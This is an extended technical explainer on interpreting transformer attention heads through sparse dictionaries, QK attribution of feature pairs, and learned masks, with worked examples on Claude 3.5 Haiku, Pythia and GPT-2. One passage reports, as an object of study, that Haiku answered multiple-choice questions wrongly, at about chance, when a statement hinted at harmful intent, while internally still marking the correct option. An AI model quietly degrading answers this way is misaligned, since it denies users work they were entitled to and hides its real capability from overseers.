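The labels of these heads may not hold across tasks. In additions, the head for "last digit 2" is active when the second number ends in 2. In subtractions, it is active when the smaller of the two numbers ends in 2, and in divisions only when the second number is exactly 2. The head therefore does not consistently track the second number. Its QK circuit determines which number it reads, and the classes in the table do not describe how.

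For a broader test, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a head from the texts on which it was most active, then use that description to predict the head's activations on other texts. They did the same for the source tokens from which the head drew its activation. Running both tests on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M gave 24 comparisons with SAEs of the same size, each based on about 100 heads or features per method. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, lower in 3, and tied in 15.

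Lorsa heads are about as easy to describe as SAE features, at least in a small model. Scores for both fell in the deeper layers, perhaps because features there are more mixed, or because GPT-4o misses long-range patterns. The test measures whether one can say when a head is active and which tokens it reads from. A head could get a perfect score even if no one knew why its query matched those keys.

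### Errors, idle heads and neighbouring layers

Lorsa reconstructs the layer's output less accurately than SAEs do, as expected, since its task is harder. The two methods' errors tend to rise and fall together across layers and across the tokens of a text, and they point in similar directions. He and colleagues take this as a sign that both methods miss something real, such as very rare features or features that do not fit a sparse description.

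Even after a search for better training settings, most Lorsa heads were inactive, as were most features in SAEs on attention outputs. The number of active heads in a Llama layer is therefore much lower than the full 32,000.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes dead SAE features to attention outputs varying in only a few directions. The MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's last two layers fit this explanation, since they also vary in few directions and have many dead features. The paper proposes initializing a dictionary's features within the directions in which the activations vary. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, now recommends this for Lorsa's value and output weights. In its code documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the team also recommends initializing the queries and keys from the original model's weights.

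A Lorsa layer imitates only one attention layer, but a behaviour may span several. Jermyn et al. tested this with SAEs on the value vectors of heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, which contain its clearest induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed only about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. If the layers had nothing in common, sharing an SAE should have reduced the number of active features only slightly. He et al. acknowledge that Lorsa's restriction to one layer is a gap in their method. They also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together through their queries and keys, as the two heads behind induction do.

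### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues began with a many-headed replacement layer of their own. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the results stayed messy and they could not train the layer well. They then turned to a simpler design that keeps the attention patterns unchanged.

It builds on the transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input so that it can stand in for the layer. An ordinary transcoder works on one token at a time, which suits an MLP. A multi-token transcoder can also move its features between tokens, by the following steps:

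1. An encoder at each source token s computes feature activations f_i(s) from the residual stream, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature i has a list of weights c_ij, one for each head j of the original layer. These combine the heads' attention patterns into one for the feature: P_i(d, s) = the sum over j of c_ij A_j(d, s).
3. The feature arrives at the destination token with strength g_i(d) = the sum over s of P_i(d, s) f_i(s).
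4. A decoder multiplies each g_i(d) by the feature's output direction and adds the results.

The weights c_ij can be negative, as with the two heads that cancelled the comma. In one common pattern, which Jermyn and colleagues could not explain, a feature weights the current token positively and the previous one negatively. Other features were easier to interpret. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

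This design allows a more direct test of attention superposition than examining SAE features. Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature had to use a single head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected unrelated tokens. Features that can combine heads have more freedom, so one would expect them to do somewhat better even without superposition. The evidence for superposition is the size of the gap and the lower interpretability of the single-head features, and the researchers considered this evidence moderate.

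The finding is consistent with the later statement by Luger and colleagues, a group that includes Jermyn. The finding describes how well thousands of features fit on average, while Luger and colleagues were asking for an example of one behaviour that someone has traced through several heads and understood.

Jermyn and colleagues also examined whether the choices of where to attend and what to move should be made together. They took features from an SAE, which learns nothing about attention, and sent them through the model's heads. These features looked somewhat worse than the multi-token transcoder's. When they trained an SAE and a single-head transcoder on a shared set of features, the result was much harder to interpret and usually no more accurate. This supports designs like Lorsa, in which one unit has both an attention pattern and an output.

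For everyday use, they preferred multi-token transcoders to SAEs on attention outputs. An SAE feature shows only where information arrives, and the heads that supply it vary from prompt to prompt. A multi-token feature shows where information comes from and where it goes, and its weights on the heads are fixed. But it uses the original attention patterns, so it does not explain how those patterns form.

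### Complete replacement models

To draw their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with transcoders but leave the attention layers in place. The link between two features at different tokens sums every path through every attention head in the layers between them, so the graph doesn't show which head carried the information.

In February 2026 OpenMOSS announced complete replacement models, which use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa layers for attention. Its software package, *Llamascopium*, can train both. Earlier work had tried the combination on a two-layer transformer, where it produced a clean graph of induction, but the model was too weak to show much else.

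The larger demonstration uses Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced in April that anyone could generate graphs for it on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Neuronpedia lists about 16,000 Lorsa heads for each of the model's layers, with 64 active at a time.

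The graphs contain two types of node, circles for transcoder features and triangles for Lorsa heads. Lin and colleagues illustrate them with a test in which a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The older graphs linked tokens directly, while the new ones can include a triangle that marks the step, in a particular layer, at which information moved. Selecting a triangle shows the texts on which the head is most active and the source tokens it read from.

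Extra nodes of this kind may add less than hoped. Jermyn and colleagues found features from attention-output SAEs only moderately useful in their graphs, because the new features often resembled those already there or were easy to guess. The more promising part of the Qwen graphs is a list attached to each Lorsa head. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that this list contains the features and pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key, that contributed most to the attention.

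A complete replacement also accumulates error. Each Lorsa layer and each transcoder leaves part of the original output unexplained, and a graph of the whole model includes all of these errors. A path through several attention steps in such a graph is best treated as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

### One copying rule or thousands of copying heads?

The SAEs on attention outputs split induction into hundreds of features, and Luger and colleagues argue that Lorsa and multi-token transcoders have the same weakness. In all three methods, each unit can write in only one direction, whereas a behaviour such as copying needs many.

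He and colleagues' own list of interpretable heads supports this. It contains separate induction heads for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Three heads in layer 6 of Pythia-160M have the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses".

Jermyn and colleagues saw the same thing in multi-token transcoders, where many induction features had almost identical weights on the heads. They grouped features by these weights to see how many output directions a typical behaviour has. The group sizes fell off smoothly, rather than splitting as they had expected into many small groups for behaviours that link specific words and a few large ones for copying. If this reflects how models work, allowing five or ten output directions per head would not fix the problem either, because no single number would suit all behaviours.

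The abandoned replacement layer would have let the number of dimensions vary from head to head. Its planned penalty on the combined complexity of a head's QK and OV circuits should, in theory, split independent word associations into separate simple heads but keep induction as one head with many dimensions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is trying another approach, which decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. Its researchers expect this to avoid splitting features needlessly, and the components may have several dimensions and span several heads. The approach has identified induction heads in a toy model.

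Splitting matters little for finding out what a head moved in a particular prompt, because a unit that copies only "you" works as well there as a general copying unit and is easier to label. The narrower unit is worse for predicting what the model will do with a word that has no unit of its own.

Another drawback is that Lorsa may split one mechanism across several heads. In the box prompts, if the model finds the jam's box and copies its letter, Lorsa might represent this with one head that copies "Z" and another that copies "O". The original prompt would activate the first head and the swapped prompt the second, so the two graphs would seem to show two mechanisms where the model has one. The shared QK circuits could in principle reveal the connection, since all heads in a group have the same attention pattern. He et al. report that heads in a group are often related, but that some groups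 have no recognisable theme.

### Why there?

A Lorsa head moves information in a simple form, as an amount of one direction in the residual stream. Its activation is a sum of one contribution per source token, with no other head involved, so it also shows where the information came from. Strictly, this describes only the replacement layer, because Lorsa is trained to match the original layer's output, not its attention patterns. If two tokens in a prompt carry the same information, Lorsa could read it from one while the original model reads it from the other, without losing accuracy. Multi-token transcoders have less room for this mistake because they can only combine attention patterns that the original model used.

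Lorsa explains more than SAEs or multi-token transcoders about why a head attends to one token and not another, because it has QK circuits that can be examined. He and colleagues examine them by removing one SAE feature at a time from the query input, leaving the keys unchanged, and measuring how much the attention pattern changes. They then do the same for the keys. They found that the "you" head depends on a "thank" feature on one side and a "previous token was 'thank'" feature on the other. For each feature they record the largest change across a million tokens, so a feature can rank high because it had a large effect at a single token. Because they alter only one side at a time, the test does not show which query feature matched which key feature.

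Lorsa heads share QK circuits in groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama, so a match between query and key may exist because it is useful to another head in the group. He and colleagues admit that this casts doubt on whether the heads can be understood independently. The circuits also have as many dimensions as those of the original heads. Lorsa simplifies what a head can move, but explaining why it attends to "Z" and not "O" still requires breaking down the dot product of two vectors with 64 or 128 numbers each.

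## How can an attention score be split into pairs of features?

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which are computed from the residual streams at the destination and source tokens. If we write each residual stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum with one term for every pair of a destination feature and a source feature. Kissane and colleagues tabulated these terms for one path into one head of GPT-2 small. Kamath and colleagues generalized this into a method called QK attribution and tried it on prompts where earlier tracing had missed the interesting part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

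### What frozen attention patterns hide

In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw, the strengths of all the links into a feature add up to the number that determines its activation. This works only because they freeze the attention patterns, since softmax is not linear. If a head at the end of the box prompt gives the token "Z" a weight of 0.99, the graph treats 0.99 as a fixed multiplier on whatever the head copies from "Z" and does not attribute that weight to any feature. If a feature affects the answer only by directing attention, its influence is missing from the graph.

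This may have happened with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph links the three missing letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly through the attention patterns.

*DifFRACT* (2026) makes the same compromise for FLUX.1, a model that generates images. It traces features through the model with the attention weights held constant, and leaves the causes of those weights to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

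### Multiplying out the score

Kamath and colleagues avoid softmax by explaining the scores that go into it. A score is bilinear in the two residual stream vectors, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. So if either vector is written as a sum, the score is the sum of the scores for each term.

An SAE trained on the residual stream supplies the sums. It describes the vector at each token as a set of active features plus two leftovers:

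x_d = (sum over i of a_i(d) v_i) + b + e_d

x_s = (sum over j of a_j(s) v_j) + b + e_s

Here a_i(d) is the activation of feature i at the destination token, and v_i is the feature's direction. The bias b is the SAE's constant offset, which is the same at every token. The error e is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. We put both lines into score(d, s) = x_dᵀ W_QK x_s, where W_QK is short for W_Qᵀ W_K, and multiply out:

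score(d, s) = (sum over i and j of a_i(d) a_j(s) (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)) + terms that contain b or e

Each feature pair contributes the product of two activations and a pair weight, v_iᵀ W_QK v_j, to the attention score. Only the activations change from prompt to prompt, because the pair weight depends only on the head's matrices and the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this separation to describe SAE features from a model's weights. One can list any head's pair weights without running the model on text, and the activations then determine which pairs contribute to the score in a given prompt.

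The other terms also have readable meanings, except for those that involve the error:

| Query side | Key side | Effect on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Feature | A match between the two tokens raises the score, and a clash lowers it |
| Bias | Feature | The head favours or avoids source tokens with this property, whatever the destination token is |
| Feature or bias | Bias | Every source token gets the same amount, so softmax cancels it |
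| Error | Anything | Unknown |
| Anything | Error | Unknown |

The terms in this table add up to the score exactly, because the error is defined as whatever the features and the bias don't account for. Two things complicate the cancellation in the third row. Most models rescale the residual stream before the head reads it, by a factor that differs between tokens. Kamath and colleagues treat this factor as fixed for the prompt and apply it to the feature directions first. Also, rotary position embeddings change the matrix between query and key, and the formula above omits them.

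The main practical difficulty is the number of terms. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly a hundred active features per token in their replacement model, which gives one head about 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. They had already noted in March 2025 that pairs of features could in principle explain attention, with this quadratic growth as the drawback. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest first, while others have trained masks that reduce the number of terms.

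We can also sort single features by their marginal contributions. A query feature's marginal contribution is the sum of its terms with every key feature, and a key feature's is the sum of its terms with every query feature. These lists are much shorter than lists of pairs, but they can hide a feature that has a positive term with one partner and a negative term with another, because the two cancel in the sum.

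The derivation works with any way of writing the residual stream as a sum, not only with SAE features, and the choice determines what the explanation is about. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, split each score by the component that wrote each part of the residual stream, such as an earlier head or an MLP. Their method needs no dictionary and only one run of the model. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, it gave the correct name more credit than any other token in 97% of prompts for GPT-2 small. But it can show that head 8.6 raised a score without showing which property of the token that head had recorded. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the weights of the QK circuit into subcomponents and writes the score as a sum over pairs of them. One can then switch pairs on and off and see the attention scores that the remaining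 pairs produce across a whole prompt.

### The boxes again, with numbers

This example uses one attention head at the last token of the original box prompt, where the hat is in box O and the jam is in box Z. All the numbers are invented, and the example leaves out scaling, the bias and the error.

The active features at the last token are "asks for a box label" (activation 2) and "jam" (activation 3). At "Z" they are "box label" (2) and "holds the jam" (3), and at "O" they are "box label" (2) and "holds the hat" (3). Three feature pairs have nonzero weights.

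| Query feature and key feature | Pair weight | Contribution at "Z" | Contribution at "O" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "asks for a box label" with "box label" | 0.5 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 |
| "jam" with "holds the jam" | 0.4 | 3 × 3 × 0.4 = 3.6 | none |
| "jam" with "holds the hat" | −0.1 | none | 3 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.9 |
| Attention score | | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The scores differ by 4.5, so "Z" gets about 90 times as much weight as "O" (e^4.5 ≈ 90). If the head attends only to these two tokens, "Z" gets about 99% of its attention. Without the two jam pairs, both tokens would score 2 and the head would split its attention evenly.

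The pair of label features makes up more than a third of the score at "Z", but it doesn't affect the choice between the boxes, because "O" gets the same 2 points from it. The label pair explains why the head attends to box labels rather than to "hat" or "Which". The list for "Z" alone doesn't show that this pair cancels, but subtracting one token's list from the other's does. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), an earlier work that split scores into feature pairs, also splits the difference between two tokens' scores. In the box example, the label pair drops out of the difference, and the two jam pairs account for all 4.5 points.

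Such a subtraction compares only two tokens, whereas softmax compares all of them at once. If the prompt had nine boxes and every label except "Z" scored 1.1, "Z" would still score 5.6 from the same feature pairs, but its share of the attention would fall to about 92%. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to every token's score, so Chen and colleagues account for the other tokens by measuring how much a component's contribution varies across all source tokens. This measures how important the component is to the whole attention pattern, but it doesn't explain why one particular token received the most attention.

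Competition can also make an experiment appear to fail. Suppose we delete "holds the jam" at "Z" to test whether it draws the head's attention. The score at "Z" drops to 2, but the score at "O" is still only 1.1 because of the clash between jam and hat. "Z" therefore keeps about 71% of the attention, even though the deleted feature contributed most of its original score.

Kamath and colleagues have attributions for every source token, including the negative ones, so they have the information about competing tokens. But they have no automatic way to pick out the negative terms that matter, so they search for them by hand. In 2026 Luger and colleagues described a kind of rule that this practice would miss altogether. A head could attend to A if A is present and otherwise to B, by giving A's keys higher scores. An analysis of the link to B would find an ordinary match and no sign that the head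 attends to B only when A is absent.

Error terms can also make a score hard to interpret. If the dictionary had no feature for "holds the jam", the score at "Z" would still be 5.6, but 3.6 points of it would appear as a match between "jam" and the error, so the most important reason for the score would be unreadable. The example also assumes that an earlier layer has already written "holds the jam" into the residual stream at "Z". The attribution for this head does not explain how the features it starts from came about.

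### Finding the heads that matter

Many heads may attend to "Z" without contributing to the answer, so explaining every score in a model would be of little use. The first step is to find the heads that carried the relevant information. Kamath and colleagues start from a link in an attribution graph and calculate how much of it each head was responsible for. They call these amounts head loadings.

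Take a feature i at source token s and a feature j in the next layer at destination token d. The loading of head h on the link between them is

a_i(s) × a_j(d) × (v_jᵀ W_O W_V v_i) × A_h(d, s)

The bracket measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the first feature into the second, and A_h(d, s) is the attention weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracket is 0.5 for each of two heads. If the heads' attention weights on the source token are 0.99 and 0.05, their loadings are 2.97 and 0.15, so the first head's score is the one worth explaining.

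For a link between different tokens, the strength of the link is the sum of the loadings of all heads in the layer, because only attention moves information between tokens. If both features are at the same token, the MLP and the residual connection also contribute.

The formula applies only to adjacent layers. In a graph made with transcoders, a link can span many layers, and the signal may pass through heads in several of them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses ten layers can go through any one of the 12 heads or none at each layer, which gives 13^10, or about 138 billion, possible routes. The different tokens the signal might pass through on the way add even more.

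So the researchers cut the routes short by placing a set of features after every attention layer, which they call checkpointing. A link then runs from one set to the next and involves at most one attention layer. It can still use several heads side by side in that layer. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to do this:

- multi-token transcoders;
- SAEs on the output of each attention layer, used alongside transcoders for the MLPs;
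- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer.

They settled on residual stream SAEs because, with the other two, reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions. The drawback is that a graph of residual stream features has to pass through the original MLP, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP with features that influence one another linearly. To trace links through the MLP, the researchers use gradients, which describe the effect of small changes around the activations on a given prompt. They warn that the resulting links may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that input.

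With both tools in hand, an analysis goes through these steps:

1. Draw the graph and pick a link whose cause is unclear.
2. Rank the heads by their loadings on that link.
3. For the top heads, list the feature pairs that raise or lower the attention score between the two tokens.
4. Change one of those features, only where it enters the queries or only where it enters the keys, and see whether attention and the answer change as the list predicts.

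### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

The older graph for the prompt about Aunt Sally showed only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath and colleagues set out to explain how the model chose that token and how the token came to contain information about "Aunt".

A small set of heads connects "Sally" to the answer. Their QK attributions show both a general search for names and a more specific search for the names of aunts and uncles, which relies on a "name of aunt/uncle" feature at the "Sally" token.

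To test this, the researchers steered the feature (scaled its activation up or down while the model ran) only in the keys of the heads with high loadings. This left the heads' values unchanged, so the heads could still copy the same information from "Sally" if they attended to it. When the researchers removed the feature from these keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt instead.

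They had to steer between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result, which is a lot for such a simple task. They suspect a hydra effect, in which another head in a later layer starts to attend when one head stops. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. This makes such experiments harder to interpret, because steering one head may do very little even if its explanation is correct. The heads that take over also don't show up in the original analysis, because they weren't attending to the token then.

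The "Aunt" information reaches "Sally" through an earlier group of heads, which link features for "Aunt" at the first "Aunt" token to "last token was Aunt" features at "Sally". The scores of these heads depended mostly on the match between "first name" query features and key features for a title before a name, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". This match can't fully explain the attention, because if a text mentions an Aunt Sally and a Mr. Jones, "Sally" should attend to the title right before it, but both titles match. Position presumably determines which title "Sally" attends to, though the researchers left that question open.

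In the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of research notes, Chris Olah describes the QK circuit of an ideal induction head in terms of features. If the current token is X, the head should favour keys that contain "the previous token was X". If the token before the current one was Y, the head should also favour keys where Y came two tokens earlier.

Haiku comes close to this on a variant of the prompt that introduces "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends after a second "Aunt Mary". It completes the text with "Sue", and two matches contribute independently to the attention. "Mary" on the query side matches "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, as Olah's rule predicts. "Name of aunt/uncle" on the query side also matches the same feature on the key side. This second match plays the role of the word two tokens back, but the feature represents a family relation, not the exact word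 "Aunt".

The other two combinations, "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle" and the reverse, contribute little. If the head reduced each token to a single query number and a single key number, every cell in the table of pairs would be its row's number times its column's number. With 3 in both diagonal cells, the other two cells would have to multiply to 9, so they could not both be weak. Since they are, the head must be making at least two separate comparisons, which means its table of contributions has a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues stress that the full picture has more parts. For instance, the query-side bias also matches general name features, which suggests that these heads attend more to names regardless of the query.

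Query and key features can match more loosely than in either prompt. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The top feature pair matches an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. This induction head is unusual only in its QK circuit, so analyzing its outputs would not have revealed the difference.

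### The opposite of "petit"

When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). The earlier graph linked features for smallness to features for largeness, and the researchers had guessed that some heads reverse the meaning of what they copy. They could not confirm this or explain how the prompt's request for an opposite would trigger such heads.

Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carries the link, and the QK attributions identified "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues turned down the "opposite" features in the queries, the model became much less likely to answer "grand", and its predictions shifted to "petit" and words with a similar meaning, such as "faible". Turning down the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect.

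Whether a head reverses a word's meaning can thus depend on what the destination token contains. A graph with frozen attention patterns shows the reversal but not what triggered it.

### How does Haiku pick option B?

Ameisen and colleagues had conjectured that when the model is asked which year the Second World War ended, it marks "1945" as correct and then attends to it. QK attribution supports this. A fairly small group of heads carries the link to the answer, and their keys match on "correct answer" features. On the query side, the bias gives these heads a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, and features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthen that tendency.

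The researchers intervened on the key side. They turned down the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and, in two further versions, added them to option A or option C. The model's answer shifted with the features, which fits the conjecture.

The method only partly explained how the model marks "1945" as correct. Two sets of features seem to contribute, one for "1945" in connection with the end of the war and one for the end of the war in the question. But error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace how the model combines the question and the date, which is the step where it uses its knowledge of history.

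Some evidence suggests that models do not generally depend on such a mark. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a token can only draw on the tokens before it, so if the options come before the question, the model cannot mark an option as correct while reading it. Likewise, in a choice between rock and scissors, it cannot mark the first option as correct before it has read the second. The author tested Llama 3 models with the question before and after the options, using three combinations of model and subject where accuracy was at least 90% in both orders. The heads that contributed most directly to the answer were nearly the same in either order, and the top ones were identical.

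That does not contradict the result for Haiku, which concerns a prompt with the question first. The same head can also attend to the same option for different reasons. With the question first, it could respond to a "correct answer" feature in the option's key. With the question last, the query could contain what the question asks and match it to the content of the option. The author acknowledges that a list of heads looks the same in both cases, while a list of feature pairs would differ. The post also keeps only models that do well in both orders, which excludes models like Llama 3.1-8B, whose accuracy in one subject fell from 92% to 55% when the question came last. The mark may well help such a model.

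The most thorough test of feature pairs on Haiku is by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, in the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They collected 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, so the model had not lost the answer. Nor did a later step reverse a correct choice, since the heads that normally attend to the correct option often attended to the other one instead. According to the QK attributions, this happened because a feature labeled "refuse and redirect" was active at the destination token. That feature usually appears when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. Here it interacted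 negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side, which lowered the attention scores.

The researchers compared this clash with the interactions of 1,000 random feature pairs in one of these heads. The clash between refusal and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. The interaction between the refusal feature and the "correct answer" feature was negligible, although a direct clash between those two would have been the natural guess. The normal match that favours the correct answer was still present, and the clash between refusal and harm detection competed with it.

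Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Turning it down only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence that the feature acts by directing attention. Results on the key side were less clear. Turning down the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer. Turning it up on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%, but only when the researchers steered at earlier layers and at more of them. They suggest that many features may share the detection of harm. They also found error terms that interact with the refusal feature in ways they had not yet worked out, so their account of the key side is incomplete.

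### Is a banana yellow?

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model uses the obvious method, which is to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features got their strongest inputs from a similar mix of banana features and general noun features at the token "banana". These inputs differed a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that would explain the opposite answers.

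Different groups of heads linked the colour to "banana" in the two prompts. The researchers call the group in the yellow prompt concordance heads and the group in the red prompt discordance heads. Both attend from the colour to "banana". In the concordance heads, yellow in the query and banana in the key raise the attention score, while red and banana lower it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. The two groups also have different OV circuits, so attention through the concordance heads produces "plausible property" and attention through the discordance heads produces "discordant statement".

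In this case the comparison happens in the attention score itself. Whether the head attends is already the result, so the head does not need to copy the colour of a banana forward for a later layer to check. A graph with frozen attention patterns contains that result as a constant, which is why the two graphs looked so alike at "banana".

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the queries at the token "yellow" by turning down one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. Concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and discordance heads attended more to it. At moderate strength, this changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head from either group also changed the answer, and scaling up several together had a stronger effect.

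It took more steering to turn a "No" into a "Yes" than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, people can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product, because the result is far too large.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku accepts "18+5=23" and rejects "18+6=23". In both cases the heads attend from "23" to the second number, and query features for numbers at intervals of 5 pair with a key feature for "5" or "6". The pairing with "5" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while the pairing with "6" does the opposite. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computes 23 or 24 and then compares it with the stated answer. It appears to recognise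 a property of the correct sum, that going from 18 to 23 is consistent with adding 5, rather than the sum itself.

The researchers acknowledge that two examples do not establish how many kinds of property these heads can check. But they did find a sign of the same difference between concordance and discordance heads in the weights as a whole. Across the dictionary, the pair weights tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. The eigenvalues of W_QK, which can be computed without a dictionary, follow the same pattern. If the matrix maps a direction onto a multiple of itself, that multiple is an eigenvalue, and a positive one means that the score goes up when the query and key sides share that direction.

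## Can a short list of the feature pairs that matter be learned?

QK attribution explains one attention score in one prompt, so it has to be repeated for each new prompt. But a head's matrices are the same for every prompt. If a few feature pairs account for most of what a head does, it should be possible to list them once and reuse the list. The obvious place to look for them is the pair weights, which don't depend on the prompt either.

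### Reading the list off the weights

For Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* computes the pair weight of every two features of a residual-stream SAE in every head of the next layer. It then applies softmax to each query feature's row of weights, as if one prompt contained every key feature in the dictionary. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten key features receive more than 95% of its simulated attention. It counts as a key hub if the ten query features that attend to it most give it more than a quarter of their simulated attention on average.

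The researchers then switched off one such feature at a time while running the models on a text that strongly activates it. For comparison, they switched off another feature that was active at the same token and had a direction of about the same length. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more than removing its counterpart in at least 93% of cases, and removing a key hub did so in at least 88%. So the weights are a good guide to which features steer attention. The researchers never tested pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that a feature steers attention through the partners that the weights assign to it.

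*Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams*, a short study of layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, draws more cautious conclusions. It finds that the connections read from the weights are often somewhat meaningful, but that those in the QK circuits are generally harder to interpret than those in the OV circuits.

### Why a large pair weight can mean nothing

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, gave two reasons to distrust such tables. One is that a pair's weight describes its two features at a standard strength, but in a real prompt the pair's contribution to the attention score is its weight multiplied by both activations. A pair with a weight of 0.4 whose features never exceed an activation of 0.5 can add at most 0.1 to a score, while a pair with a weight of 0.05 adds 4 when its features reach activations of 10 and 8. Ranking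 by weight would still put the first pair above the second.

A pair also adds nothing if its features never occur in the same text, or only occur in the wrong order. For example, a query feature for the greeting "Dear" and a key feature for "Yours sincerely" rarely interact, because heads can only look back and a letter's greeting comes first. Their pair weight may still be large. GPT-2 small has to fit thousands of features into queries and keys of 64 numbers, so many of them must overlap. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that a model might even learn to overlap features that never interact, since this does no harm. Some of the largest numbers in the table could then belong to pairs that have no effect.

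The simulated softmax doesn't solve either problem, because it treats every feature as present at equal strength. Finding out which pairs matter requires knowing the model's inputs as well as its weights.

### Two dictionaries and a mask

Wynroe and Sharkey therefore used training to select the pairs. They did this in two stages on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small.

Wynroe and Sharkey began by training two sparse dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys. Each takes in the residual stream at the layer's input, represents it with a few active features out of 2,400, and outputs the queries or the keys of all 12 heads. Wynroe and Sharkey argued against the usual objective of reproducing those vectors as accurately as possible, because much of the variation in queries and keys has no effect on attention. If a token's score is so low that softmax gives it almost no weight, it makes no difference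 whether the score is −8 or −12, and a dictionary that captures the difference wastes features.

So they trained the dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern instead. The main loss was the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's own pattern and the pattern computed from the reconstructed queries and keys. Two extra losses paired the reconstructed keys with the model's own queries, and the reconstructed queries with the model's own keys. Without them, both dictionaries could have learned vectors rotated by the same arbitrary amount, which leaves every dot product unchanged. A sparsity penalty kept the number of active features at 14 to 20 in each dictionary.

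The change of objective seems to have let Wynroe and Sharkey use far fewer features. When they briefly tried the usual objective, they needed about 16,000 features to get a comparably good attention pattern, although they hadn't tuned that version carefully.

The next stage was to pick out the pairs. The two dictionaries together give a table with one entry for every combination of query feature, key feature and head, or 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 ≈ 69 million entries. Wynroe and Sharkey attached a multiplier to every entry and computed each head's scores directly from the table:

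score(d, s) = the sum over i and j of f_i(d) × m_ij × M_ij × g_j(s), plus a bias term

Here f_i(d) and g_j(s) are the activations of the query and key features, M_ij is the head's table entry for the pair, and m_ij is the multiplier. All multipliers started at 1. Training minimized the KL divergence from the model's own pattern plus a penalty that pushes the multipliers towards zero. The multipliers form a mask that keeps a pair only if removing it would make the pattern noticeably worse on real text. This deals with both objections to raw weights. A pair with weak activations barely changes the pattern, and a pair whose features never occur together doesn't change it at all, so the penalty removes them.

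### How short is the list?

The mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer. This is less impressive than it sounds, as Wynroe and Sharkey point out in a footnote, because between 80% and 95% of the features in the dictionaries had died during training, meaning they were no longer active on any text. Removing an entry with a dead feature has no effect.

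| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries that join two live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 0.9 million |
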